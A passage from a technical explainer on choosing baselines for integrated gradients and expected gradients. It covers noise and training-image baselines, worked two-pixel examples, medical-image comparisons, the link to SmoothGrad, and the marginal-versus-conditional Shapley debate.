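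A single random draw leaves speckle, though. A mid-grey pixel has a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of its baseline value. (For a pure black or white pixel the chance is 5%, because the baseline can differ in only one direction.) A pixel this close to its baseline scores at most a tenth as much as a neighbour with the same colour and average gradient whose baseline value is at the end of the range. In a 224 by 224 greyscale picture of mid-tones, this would affect about 5,000 randomly scattered pixels. Colour pictures have fewer gaps, because all three channels would have to match, which happens to about one mid-toned pixel in a thousand. The brightness of their maps is still uneven. The sign of the score is random too, since the baseline is equally likely to be darker or lighter than a mid-grey pixel.

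The two-pixel model gives an idea of the size of the effect, again for the image (1, 0.5).

| Noise draw | Score of the white pixel | Score of the grey pixel | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.56 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| (0.7, 0.45) | 0.1425 | 0.0425 | 0.185 |

Both rows satisfy completeness, and they use the same network and image. Only the noise draw differs, so anyone who publishes a map made from one draw should also record the random seed. Averaging over many draws, covered in the next section, evens out the speckle.

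Averaging over noise baselines doesn't change how the network responds to noise. Goh and colleagues point out that a noise image is itself an outlier that the network has never seen, and conclude that explanations based on it are no more meaningful than those based on black. With a noise baseline, Xu and colleagues found highlights outside the relevant regions in photographs of a starfish, a fur coat and retinas with diabetic eye disease. In one retina, the map correctly marked the fatty deposits that doctors look for, but also marked a bright spot on the optic disc that the camera had produced. The blur path did not mark that spot. In another retina, the noise baseline marked the abnormal new blood vessels along with numerous spots that seemed to have no clinical meaning. Xu and colleagues chose these few examples while proposing a rival method, but the examples are at least consistent with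 the mechanism they describe, in which fading to noise creates new spots.

### Gaussian noise around the picture

The fourth baseline, x′ = x + ε, adds random noise to the picture. Each value of ε comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues had used the same kind of noise in SmoothGrad. Because x − x′ = −ε, each score is −ε times the average gradient, so the multiplier doesn't depend on the picture's own colours. This baseline treats a missing pixel as one whose value is uncertain, and σ sets how uncertain.

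With a small σ, the baseline is nearly identical to the image and the network gives nearly the same output for both, so the scores add up to almost zero. The short path also stays where the network has saturated, which is the problem integrated gradients was meant to solve. The resulting map is close to the plain gradient map with each pixel multiplied by a random number.

With a large σ, the result depends on how values outside the valid range are handled. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee truncate the bell curve, keeping only the part inside the range, and observe that the baseline then approaches uniform noise as σ grows. This happens because the part of a very wide bell curve between 0 and 1 is almost flat. For a mid-grey pixel with σ = 1, the ends of the range are already 88% as likely as the middle. A black pixel needs a larger σ to get this close to uniform, since white is 61% as likely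 as black with σ = 1 and 95% as likely with σ = 3.

Many programs would instead clip, moving each out-of-range value to the nearest end of the range. With σ = 1, clipping turns a mid-grey pixel pure black 31% of the time and pure white another 31%. As σ grows, the result approaches a random mixture of black and white pixels, not uniform noise. Clipping also brings back the old blind spot at random. For any σ, half of the draws for a pure black pixel are negative, and clipping returns them to black, so the pixel's score for those draws is exactly zero.

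The effect of the noise's σ depends on the pixel scale. A σ of 1 swamps an image with values from 0 to 1 but is invisible on one with values from 0 to 255. After the ImageNet normalisation described in the previous section, a σ of 1 corresponds to a bit under a quarter of the original range.

### Side-by-side comparisons

The figures in the *Distill* article compare all four baselines on the same four photographs, and readers can adjust the width of the blur and of the Gaussian noise with a slider. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee think the blurred and Gaussian baselines give reasonable-looking maps, as does averaging over training images. They add that four images are too few to be confident of this, and that it would take user studies with many more images.

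Their caution makes sense because, if two baselines were equally good, one of them would still look better on all four photographs one time in eight. Even if a particular baseline won all four, that result would be consistent, at the usual 5% level, with it looking better on as few as 47% of photographs overall. The figures also show only images the network classified correctly, although people often want explanations for its mistakes.

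Viewers also judge a map by whether it highlights the object, and more photographs wouldn't fix that. To show how this can mislead, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee altered MNIST digits so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner revealed the correct label, and the network relied heavily on that patch. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, outlined the digit clearly, while the more accurate map highlighted the corner. Since a blurred baseline emphasises edges, its maps may well look convincing whether or not the network depends on those edges.

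Medical images allow a firmer test because experts can outline the diseased region. Geiger and colleagues compared standard baselines on pressure recordings from the oesophagus (manometry), chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. They measured the share of total attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
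| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Black was the best of the four baselines on two datasets, and blur was best on the third. Uniform noise was worst on two. It is a bit surprising that black did best on manometry, because the disease can show up there as missing pressure, which appears as low intensity, and Geiger and colleagues argue that a black baseline suppresses exactly those pixels. On the brain scans, my guess is that black may benefit from the black background around the head, which automatically gets zero attribution. In every cell of the table, most of the attribution lies outside the outline. That could be a fault of the maps, or the network may use information from elsewhere in the image, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge.

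Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with 9,684 ImageNet photographs and 141 retinal images. Their main measure was the chance that a pixel inside the region marked by people outranks one outside it. On the photographs, this was 0.710 for black, 0.709 for noise and 0.738 for the blur path. On the retinas it was 0.828, 0.827 and 0.831, so the baseline hardly affected this measure. They also used F1, which is higher when a map covers more of the marked region and highlights less outside it. Noise had the highest F1 on the retinas, at 0.344, compared with 0.307 for black and 0.293 for the blur path.

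Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, ruled out a black baseline for skin cancer images because dark colour is a sign of melanoma. They used uniform noise and Gaussian noise with σ = 1 instead. With both, the maps of an ordinary network were noisy. The maps became much clearer, and mostly stayed within the lesion, when they trained the network on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training). The Gaussian-baseline maps also differed noticeably between networks trained identically except for the random seed, so a difference between two maps in a figure can come from the training run as well as from the baseline.

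*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) lists further comparisons, including one on brain imaging with black, uniform, Gaussian and mixed noise baselines, and one on ImageNet with black, Gaussian noise and maximum-distance baselines. In both, different baselines gave different maps.

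## What does expected gradients compute when it averages over many baselines?

Averaging the maps from many random-noise baselines evens out the speckle that a single draw leaves. Expected gradients is this kind of average, with baselines drawn from a reference distribution, which is a collection of images or a rule for generating them. Erion, Janizek and Sturmfels, with Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, introduced it in a 2019 preprint and published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. By default they use the whole training set, with every image equally likely, but the formula works for any reference distribution.

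### The definition and the algorithm

Let IGᵢ(x, x′) be the score that integrated gradients gives pixel i of the picture x against the baseline x′, and let p(x′) be the probability density of that baseline in the reference distribution. Expected gradients weights each score by the probability of its baseline:

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p(x′) dx′

Writing out the integrated gradients formula gives a double integral:

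EGᵢ(x) = ∫ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) [ ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα ] p(x′) dx′

The inner integral runs along the line from one baseline to the image, and the outer one runs over all the baselines. Computing both as nested sums, with 300 steps per line and 1,000 baselines, would take 300,000 gradients for a single attribution map.

Both integrals are averages, though. Integrating over α from 0 to 1 gives the average over values of α drawn uniformly from that range, and integrating against p(x′) gives the average over baselines drawn from the reference distribution D. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ doesn't depend on α, so it can move inside the inner integral, and the two averages become one:

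EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

The symbol E stands for the average over both random draws. This form leads directly to an algorithm:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from the reference distribution and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Form the blend x′ + α(x − x′), compute the gradient there, and multiply each pixel's gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
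3. Repeat with fresh draws and average the results.

The algorithm computes one gradient per repetition, at a single point on the line from that repetition's baseline to the picture.

In the two-pixel model f = x₁ × x₂, the picture is again (1, 0.5), a white pixel next to a mid-grey one, but black and white baselines are now equally likely. Suppose the first draw is the black baseline with α = 0.6. The blend is (0.6, 0.3), and the gradient there is (0.3, 0.6). Multiplying the gradient by the pixels' differences from the baseline, 1 and 0.5, gives 0.3 for each pixel. Suppose the second draw is the white baseline with α = 0.25. The blend is (1, 0.875), the gradient is (0.875, 1), and the differences are 0 and −0.5, so the products are 0 and −0.5. The two draws average 0.15 for the white pixel and −0.1 for the grey one. With more draws, the averages approach 0.125 and −0.125.

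### What the scores add up to

For any single baseline, completeness says that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging both sides over the baselines gives the version that holds for expected gradients:

sum of all scores = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

The exact scores add up to the output for the picture minus the average output over the reference distribution. In the example above, the outputs at black and white are 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. The output for the picture is also 0.5, so the scores add up to zero.

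When the baselines come from the training set, a pixel's score measures how it moved the output away from the average output over that set. ImageNet has 1000 classes with similar numbers of training images, so the average softmax output for any one class is about 0.001. If the output for an image is 0.99, its pixel scores therefore add up to about 0.989, which is nearly the whole output. This meets the 2017 condition that the baseline's output should be close to zero. A medical network whose average output for a disease was 0.3 across its training scans wouldn't meet it. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the same average to bank forecasts, notes that the scores then explain how a forecast differs from an expected forecast, rather than how two particular runs differ.

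Many software packages offer expected gradients under the name Gradient SHAP. The version in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also adds random noise to the picture. The first term of the total is then the average of F over noisy copies of the picture instead of F(x), so the scores won't add up exactly as above.

Averaging preserves most of the other properties of integrated gradients. A pixel that doesn't affect the network's output has a zero gradient everywhere, so it scores zero. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Erion and colleagues also state that expected gradients treats interchangeable pixels alike, but this needs a condition on the reference distribution. The pixels in the two-pixel model are interchangeable, but if every baseline were (0, 1), the picture (0.5, 0.5) would get scores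 of 0.375 and −0.125. The scores are guaranteed to be equal only if the reference distribution stays the same when the two pixels are swapped. Landscape photographs, with bright sky at the top and dark ground at the bottom, don't meet this condition.

### Averaging maps and averaging baselines

A possible shortcut is to average the baselines into one image and run integrated gradients once from it. We can test this shortcut on the two-pixel model with a black and a white baseline, whose average is mid-grey.

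| Baseline | Score of the white pixel | Score of the grey pixel | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average of the black and white maps | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| One mid-grey image | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last two rows disagree because the white pixel's score against a baseline (a, b), which is (x₁x₂ + x₁b − x₂a − ab)/2, contains the product ab. The other terms have the same average whether we average the baselines first or average the scores. The average of ab over black and white is 0.5, but the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging the scores therefore gives each pixel a score 0.125 lower, half the difference, than averaging the baselines first.

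The excess is the covariance of the two baseline pixels, which is positive when they tend to be bright together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually are, so the mean image is a poor substitute for the full set of baselines when a network responds to combinations of pixels. In uniform noise the pixels vary independently, so the covariance is zero. In this model, averaging over infinitely many noise images gives the same scores as one mid-grey baseline.

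A linear model doesn't respond to combinations at all. If F(x) is a constant plus the sum of wᵢxᵢ, the gradient for pixel i is the weight wᵢ everywhere, and the integrated gradients score is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Averaging over baselines gives

EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ)

where meanᵢ is the average value of pixel i over the reference distribution. For a linear model, then, expected gradients is the same as integrated gradients with the mean image as its single baseline. Any pixel at its mean value scores zero, however large its weight.

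### Does averaging remove the blind spot?

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* presents expected gradients as a way to avoid forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant. The figures in the journal version support this for black pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives no attribution to the empty middle of a handwritten 0 or to the gap at the top of a 4, which would look like a 9 if the gap were filled in. Expected gradients highlights both regions because many training digits have ink there.

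In the linear model, averaging over baselines can move the blind spot instead of removing it. The average ImageNet colour is a warm grey, so if the ImageNet training set supplied the baselines for a linear classifier, warm-grey pixels would get almost no credit. The map would look much like the one a user gets by accident from a baseline of zeros after normalisation.

Real networks aren't linear, and the general case has one more term. Let G be the average gradient for pixel i along the line from a given baseline. Then

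EGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − meanᵢ) × E[G] − Cov(x′ᵢ, G)

The first term is zero for a pixel at its mean value, as in the linear model. The second is the covariance between the baseline's value at that pixel and the average gradient along the path from that baseline. It can give a mean-coloured pixel a nonzero score if the network's response to the pixel changes with its value. For example, a one-pixel network that detects mid-grey might output 1 at 0.5, falling linearly to 0 at black and white. A mid-grey baseline gives a mid-grey pixel a score of 0, averaging over black and white baselines gives it 1, and averaging over uniform noise gives it 0.5. In the two-pixel model, however, uniform noise gives the grey pixel 0, although blacking it out would reduce the output from 0.5 to 0.

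Averaging removes the guarantee that pixels of one colour will score zero, but pixels near the average can still score far below their true importance. How far below depends on how nonlinear the network is between the baselines and the image, which the attribution map doesn't show. A pixel is still guaranteed to score zero if it has the same value in the image and in every baseline. This is harmless in the corners of MNIST images, which are nearly always black.

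### What the averaging costs

The sum that approximates ordinary integrated gradients uses evenly spaced steps, and for a smooth network its error is inversely proportional to the number of steps. With random sampling, the error shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb of 100 random points for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 for 1%.

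The two-pixel model gives similar figures. With uniform-noise baselines, the white pixel's exact score is 0.25, and the standard deviation of one draw is 0.17. The typical error is 0.017 (7% of the score) after 100 draws and 0.008 (3%) after 500. The grey pixel's exact score is zero, but after 500 draws its estimated score will typically be about 0.01 above or below that. A map of absolute values would show this error as faint speckle.

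Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee saw the same thing on photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. With 500 samples for each method, the sum of the scores from expected gradients was further from the required total than the sum from a single baseline. They consider it subjective whether avoiding colour-blindness is worth this larger error.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* tests how many baselines are enough on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples, and finds that scores from 100 to 200 baselines were close to those from all 1,000. The paper therefore uses 200 baselines for its benchmarks and ImageNet maps, and 100 for its maps of smaller images. But the synthetic examples had only 60 features each, so the test doesn't establish that 200 samples are enough for a photograph with 150,528 input numbers. The amount of sampling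 in more recent papers varies widely. *FRInGe* (2026) uses eight baselines with 16 steps each, for a total of 128 gradients, while *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 samples for one language model and, for another, 1,024 samples for each of three reference collections.

Suppose we compute N gradients in total, at m random points on the line from each of N/m baselines. The variance of a pixel's score is then (m × B + W)/N, where B is the variance of the score from one baseline to another and W is the variance between points on the same line. This is smallest at m = 1, which is why the algorithm draws a new baseline for every gradient. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also reports that one point per baseline works well for straight lines, although its own curved paths need more points.

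Choosing points by a fixed rule along each line, as in *FRInGe*, gives a more accurate integral for that line than choosing them at random, but it leaves fewer baselines to average over. It also weakens the completeness check. If the integrals along eight lines are accurate, the scores will add up to the image's output minus the average output of those eight baselines, even if the eight are unlike the rest of the collection. A better check is to compute the map twice with separately drawn baselines and compare the results.

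Averaging over more noise baselines makes the maps smoother. Goh and colleagues averaged the maps from 1, 5, 10 and 20 noise images on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 steps for each baseline. They measured roughness by the differences between neighbouring pixels at several scales. On DenseNet121, roughness fell from 1.62 with one noise image to 1.39 with twenty, compared with 1.52 for a black baseline. They also measured how far the output fell when they replaced the highest-scoring regions. This barely changed between one noise image and twenty, so the extra 950 gradients per photograph mostly improved the map's appearance.

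Baniecki and colleagues reduce the number of gradient evaluations by selecting a small subset of the data whose statistics match the whole, instead of drawing baselines at random. They often reach the same error with a half to a third of the evaluations. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) consider one special reference distribution, the blends of a starting baseline with the picture itself. They prove that averaging over these baselines equals a single weighted integral along the original line, which removes the randomness and takes no more computation than one ordinary map.

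The drawback of this saving is that it gives the most weight to gradients near the picture, which are the ones that saturation shrinks. If all the blends are equally likely, the weight at position α is α. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2 and a starting baseline of 0, this weighting lowers the score from 1 to 0.25. Kamalov and colleagues calculate that it also cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third, which cuts the standard deviation to 58%. In this example, the score therefore shrinks more than the noise.

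### Why Erion and colleagues wanted a cheap estimate

The sampling form makes more sense given its original purpose, which was to control how a network learns. An attribution prior is a penalty on a network's attributions during training. Instead of minimising only the prediction error, the training procedure minimises

prediction error + λ × Ω(scores)

where Ω measures how far the scores are from what the designer wants and λ sets how much this matters. For images, Erion and colleagues wanted neighbouring pixels to have similar scores, so their Ω adds up the absolute differences between neighbours. They first divide each map by its standard deviation, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores without changing their pattern.

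The training procedure has to compute these scores for every picture at every step. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradients per picture, and an earlier group found that penalising it could make training take up to 30 times as long. Expected gradients can use a single draw (k = 1) per picture at each step. One draw gives a very noisy score, but the noise averages out over thousands of training steps, as it does when training estimates the prediction error from small batches. The baselines require no extra loading, since each picture can use another from the same batch.

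Erion and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained the network VGG16 five times with the penalty and five times without it, then added random noise to the test pictures. At high noise levels the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, and its maps were smoother. On clean pictures its accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary network. They had chosen the λ that gave the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1%, accuracy was 0.925, but the gain in robustness was small, and penalising plain gradients also gave a small gain.

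This result is about training. It doesn't show that expected gradients explains a finished network better, because the smoother maps come from a different network. The gain in robustness also doesn't depend much on having many baselines. Erion and colleagues trained with a variant that keeps one fixed baseline and draws only α at random. They found that this variant was also much more robust than the other methods, and that the random α accounted for most of the improvement over a penalty based on integrated gradients. Many baselines did matter for the maps, since only the full version highlighted both the foreground and important parts of the background.

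Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, object to estimating expected gradients from a single draw. Completeness holds for the average over all draws but not for a one-sample estimate, and two runs on the same network can give different maps. In their experiments, the one-sample estimate also made a less effective penalty than a method with exact scores. They instead remove the constant bias terms from every layer of the network. For common architectures, doubling the brightness of every pixel then exactly doubles the output, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the picture, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline needs only one gradient. However, the baseline must be zero, so pixels with value zero get no attribution, which is the problem expected gradients was designed to avoid.

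### The 18 synthetic benchmarks

Erion and colleagues also compared the attribution methods using 18 measures from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). Each measure ranks the features by their scores, then removes some and keeps others. The measures differ in whether they keep or remove the top-ranked features, whether they rank by positive, negative or absolute scores, and how they replace a removed feature (with its mean, a value from another example, or an estimate from the remaining features). One measure masks features with their means, starting with the least positive, and records how high the output rises. On this measure, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667, plain gradients 0.096 and a random ranking 0.033.

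Expected gradients came first on 17 of the 18 measures, and integrated gradients won the other by 0.920 to 0.919. The reported significance level, 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. This calculation treats the measures as independent, but they all test the same scores for the same network on the same 100 examples. A small advantage in one will usually appear in the others, so the evidence is weaker than the significance level implies.

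The margin of 3.731 to 3.667 is under 2%, partly because of how the data was designed. Each example has 60 random features with a mean of zero, and the correct answer is a linear function of them. A network that has learned this function well is nearly linear, and for a linear model expected gradients equals integrated gradients with the mean as baseline. The mean here is close to zero, so a zero baseline would give almost the same scores. In a second dataset, with independent features, the two methods scored 4.096 and 4.055 on the same measure.

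We can learn little about images from these benchmarks. Zero is the average value of each feature in this data, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a missing feature, and the black whale problem cannot arise. The data contains groups of three correlated features but nothing like the edges, textures and flat regions of a photograph. Replacing features with their mean also favours a method whose scores measure distance from the mean. The results do show that plain gradients are far worse than either method at ranking features, but they don't show which baseline to use for images. Tests that delete pixels from ImageNet photographs are more relevant to that choice, though they have problems of their own.

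### Noise around the picture, and SmoothGrad

Expected gradients has a close relative in SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the picture. The connection appears when the baselines are the Gaussian ones from the previous section, x′ = x + ε, where the noise ε has standard deviation σ. The difference x − x′ is again −ε, and the blend is

x′ + α(x − x′) = x + ε − αε = x + (1 − α)ε

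Substituting both into the formula for expected gradients gives

EGᵢ(x) = −E[ εᵢ × ∂F(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ ]

The formula printed in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* lacks the minus sign. The derivation correctly sets x′ − x equal to ε, but then substitutes ε for x − x′. Goh and colleagues leave out the same sign in their link between the two methods. For the one-pixel function F(x) = x², the average output over baselines x + ε is x² + σ², so by completeness the score must be −σ², but the formula without the minus sign gives +σ². The error doesn't affect maps of absolute values, but it would swap the colours of a signed map.

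Expected gradients still differs from SmoothGrad in two ways. SmoothGrad takes gradients only at the noisy copies (α = 0), while expected gradients also takes them at points between each copy and the picture. Expected gradients also multiplies each gradient by minus the noise, while the original SmoothGrad uses the gradient alone (one variant multiplies it by the noisy picture). This second difference has a large effect on what the score means.

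To find out what, we can use Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian noise. If ε has mean zero and standard deviation σ, then for a smooth function g

E[ε × g(ε)] = σ² × E[g′(ε)]

The average of noise times a function depends only on how fast the function changes. If g is constant, positive and negative values of ε cancel and the average is zero. In our case g is the gradient at the blended picture, and its rate of change is (1 − α) times the second derivative of F. Therefore

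EGᵢ(x) = −σ² × E[ (1 − α) × ∂²F(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ² ]

The score depends only on the curvature of F. The baseline is equally likely to be darker or brighter than the picture, so the contributions of a steady slope cancel. If the curvature has a constant value c, the score is −σ²c/2, because the average of 1 − α is one half. For a linear model every score is zero, which also follows from the earlier formula wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ), since the mean of these baselines is the picture itself.

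Stein's lemma needs a smooth function, and a network built from ReLUs isn't smooth. Its output is made of flat facets, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the last formula would wrongly give every pixel a score of zero. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *SmoothHess*, a study of how pairs of features interact. They proved that the average of noise times gradient, divided by σ², equals the curvature of a smoothed version of the network, whose output at each picture is the Gaussian-weighted average of the original outputs around it. For a single ReLU with its kink exactly at the picture, the expected gradients score is about −0.4σ, which completeness confirms.

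SmoothGrad gives the slope of the same smoothed network, so the two methods measure different properties of one function. If the output rises steadily as a pixel gets brighter, that pixel has a large SmoothGrad value but an expected gradients score near zero. When a pixel is already at the best value for the class, noise in either direction lowers the output, so its SmoothGrad value is near zero and its expected gradients score is positive.

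Published maps don't separate slope and curvature this cleanly, because the slope cancels only on average. With k samples and a slope of w, a random score remains with a standard deviation of σ|w|/√k, which is about 4.5% of σ|w| for the 500 samples in the *Distill* article. This remainder shrinks in proportion to σ, while the curvature term shrinks in proportion to σ², so for weak noise a map of absolute values may be mostly a speckled copy of the gradient map.

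The second reason is that the *Distill* article keeps the noise within the valid range of pixel values. A black pixel's baseline can then only be brighter, by 0.8σ on average when σ is small, so the slope w adds about −0.8σw to the score instead of canceling out. A mid-grey pixel with the same slope gets no such contribution. As a result, the scores of the darkest and brightest pixels reflect mainly slope, and those of the mid-tones mainly curvature.

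## Which images should the average run over?

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a reference distribution, but the attribution map still depends on which distribution the user chooses. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ask whether averaging has "simply postponed the problem". Noise centred on the picture gives scores that mostly measure curvature, while training images give scores that measure how far the output departs from its average.

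A single baseline gives a missing pixel one value. A reference distribution specifies how likely each value is and how the values of different pixels are related. In uniform noise, each pixel is independent of the others, so two neighbouring pixels in a greyscale image differ, on average, by a third of the range from black to white, whereas neighbours in a photograph usually have nearly the same value.

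Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee suspect that this assumption is why averaging over noise gives smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so a network could respond to one pixel in a patch and ignore the rest. Independent noise breaks the link between neighbouring pixels, and they suggest that each pixel then receives credit separately. This can't fully explain the smoothness, because changing the baseline doesn't change the network's weights, and a pixel that the network ignores still scores zero against noise.

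Training images keep the correlations between pixels. They also reflect how people take and collect photos, tending to have the object in the middle and the sky at the top. Averaging over them therefore roughly treats a missing pixel at the centre of an ImageNet picture as part of some other object, and one in a corner as part of some other background.

### Can other photographs stand for an unknown value?

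The *Distill* article argues for averaging over training images. Supervised learning already assumes that these images and the ones the network will see later come from the same distribution. If we don't know a pixel's value, it is natural to treat it as varying the way that pixel does across the distribution. The training set is a large sample from that distribution, so we don't need to invent a noise model.

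The argument supports less than it seems to, because each baseline is a complete picture of something else. If we explain a goldfinch and draw a lorry as the baseline, integrated gradients compares the bird's wing with whatever part of the lorry is in the same place. Averaging over thousands of draws gives the average of many comparisons with known pictures, which isn't obviously the same as not knowing the pixel. If someone covered one pixel of the wing, we would guess yellow from the pixels around it. A pixel from a random photograph is drawn without regard to those neighbours, so it could be lorry red or road grey.

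Averaging over training images also gives the network blends that hardly any training image resembles. Halfway along the line, it receives a double exposure of, say, a goldfinch and a lorry. If the two photographs are unrelated and have equal contrast, the blend has about 71% of that contrast. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee concede that the blends fall outside the training distribution unless one makes "some strange convexity assumption", meaning that mixtures of natural images are also natural images. Using training images as baselines puts the start of each line inside the distribution, but not the blends. The blends in a fade to black may even be closer to the distribution, since they look like real underexposed photographs.

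### True to the model or true to the data

Guessing the covered pixel from its neighbours would be a different method, and researchers disagree about whether it would be better. Most of the debate has been about Shapley values, a relative of integrated gradients from game theory. To compute Shapley values, we add the features of an input one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when each feature is added. The features not yet added still need values. We can draw these without regard to the features already present (the interventional or marginal choice) or so that they fit the features already present (the conditional or observational choice).

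Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example that works well for pixels. Suppose two pixels are always equal, both black (0) or both white (1), each half of the time, and the network simply outputs the first pixel:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

The picture is (1, 1). Its output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must sum to 0.5. Under the conditional choice, if we know pixel 2 is white, we know pixel 1 is white too, and the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Pixel 2 therefore gets 0.5 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, which averages to 0.25. Under the marginal choice, fixing pixel 2 doesn't change the expected output, so pixel 2 gets 0.

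| Method | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values, marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected gradients over the same images | 0.5 | 0 |

Expected gradients gives the marginal answer here for any reference distribution, because the gradient for pixel 2 is zero everywhere. Training images are realistic baselines, but using them doesn't make expected gradients a conditional method.

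Janzing and colleagues think the zero is right, for a causal reason. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, we imagine setting it by hand. This breaks its dependence on the other inputs, so they should keep their ordinary distribution.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for the conditional choice. The data manifold is the region that real inputs occupy, and the marginal choice leaves it by splicing part of one input into another. The network was not trained on spliced inputs, so its behaviour on them is uncontrolled. They tested this on an outlier detector with 20 features, where every outlier was an outlier because its first five features disagreed with the rest. The marginal scores failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases when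 the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds of cases at the highest noise level. The conditional scores made far fewer errors. An outlier detector is an unusually hard case for splicing, though, because the spliced inputs are themselves outliers.

Their experiment on census data is harder to dismiss. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any response to the person's sex. The two networks agreed on over 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional scores were similar for both. Someone checking the second network for bias would find none in the marginal scores, although its predictions were the same as before for almost everyone.

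On handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues found that the conditional maps clearly showed the strokes and important gaps, while the marginal maps were fainter and more spread out. This clarity is limited evidence about the network, because Frye and colleagues also prove that, for an ideal model, conditional scores describe how the information in the data relates to the labels. We would therefore expect such scores to show a clear digit however the network reached its answer.

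The two-pixel example shows a drawback of each approach. Networks that output x₁, x₂ or the average of the two agree on every image in the data. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for all three, so they don't distinguish the networks. Expected gradients does, giving (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) respectively. But the networks' outputs differ only when one pixel is black and the other white, which never happens in the data. The difference would matter if a sticker, a camera fault or an attacker changed one pixel.

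Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features, up to ten of them, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the model's output changes when the feature is set to its average. In another experiment, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores identified more of those 40 genes, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others.

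Chen and colleagues conclude that staying true to the model is best for most explanations of AI systems, since the aim is usually to explain the system itself. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to both options, because conditional scores require a further model of how the features depend on one another, while marginal scores rely on inputs outside the training distribution. For a person who wants to know what an image classifier responds to, expected gradients uses the sensible option, but it has the weakness that Frye and colleagues describe.

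### Drawing baselines from similar images

One fix is to use baselines closer to the picture. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background. A photograph from an unrelated class differs from the picture in its background as well as its object, so the background can receive credit wherever the network responds to it. Their evidence for the overrating is a handful of example maps, and it holds only if the viewer is right that the network ignores the background.

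Their method clusters all the training images by the network's logits. To explain a picture, it divides that picture's cluster into smaller groups and uses the image nearest the centre of each group as a baseline, weighted by the size of the group. The rest of the method is the same as expected gradients.

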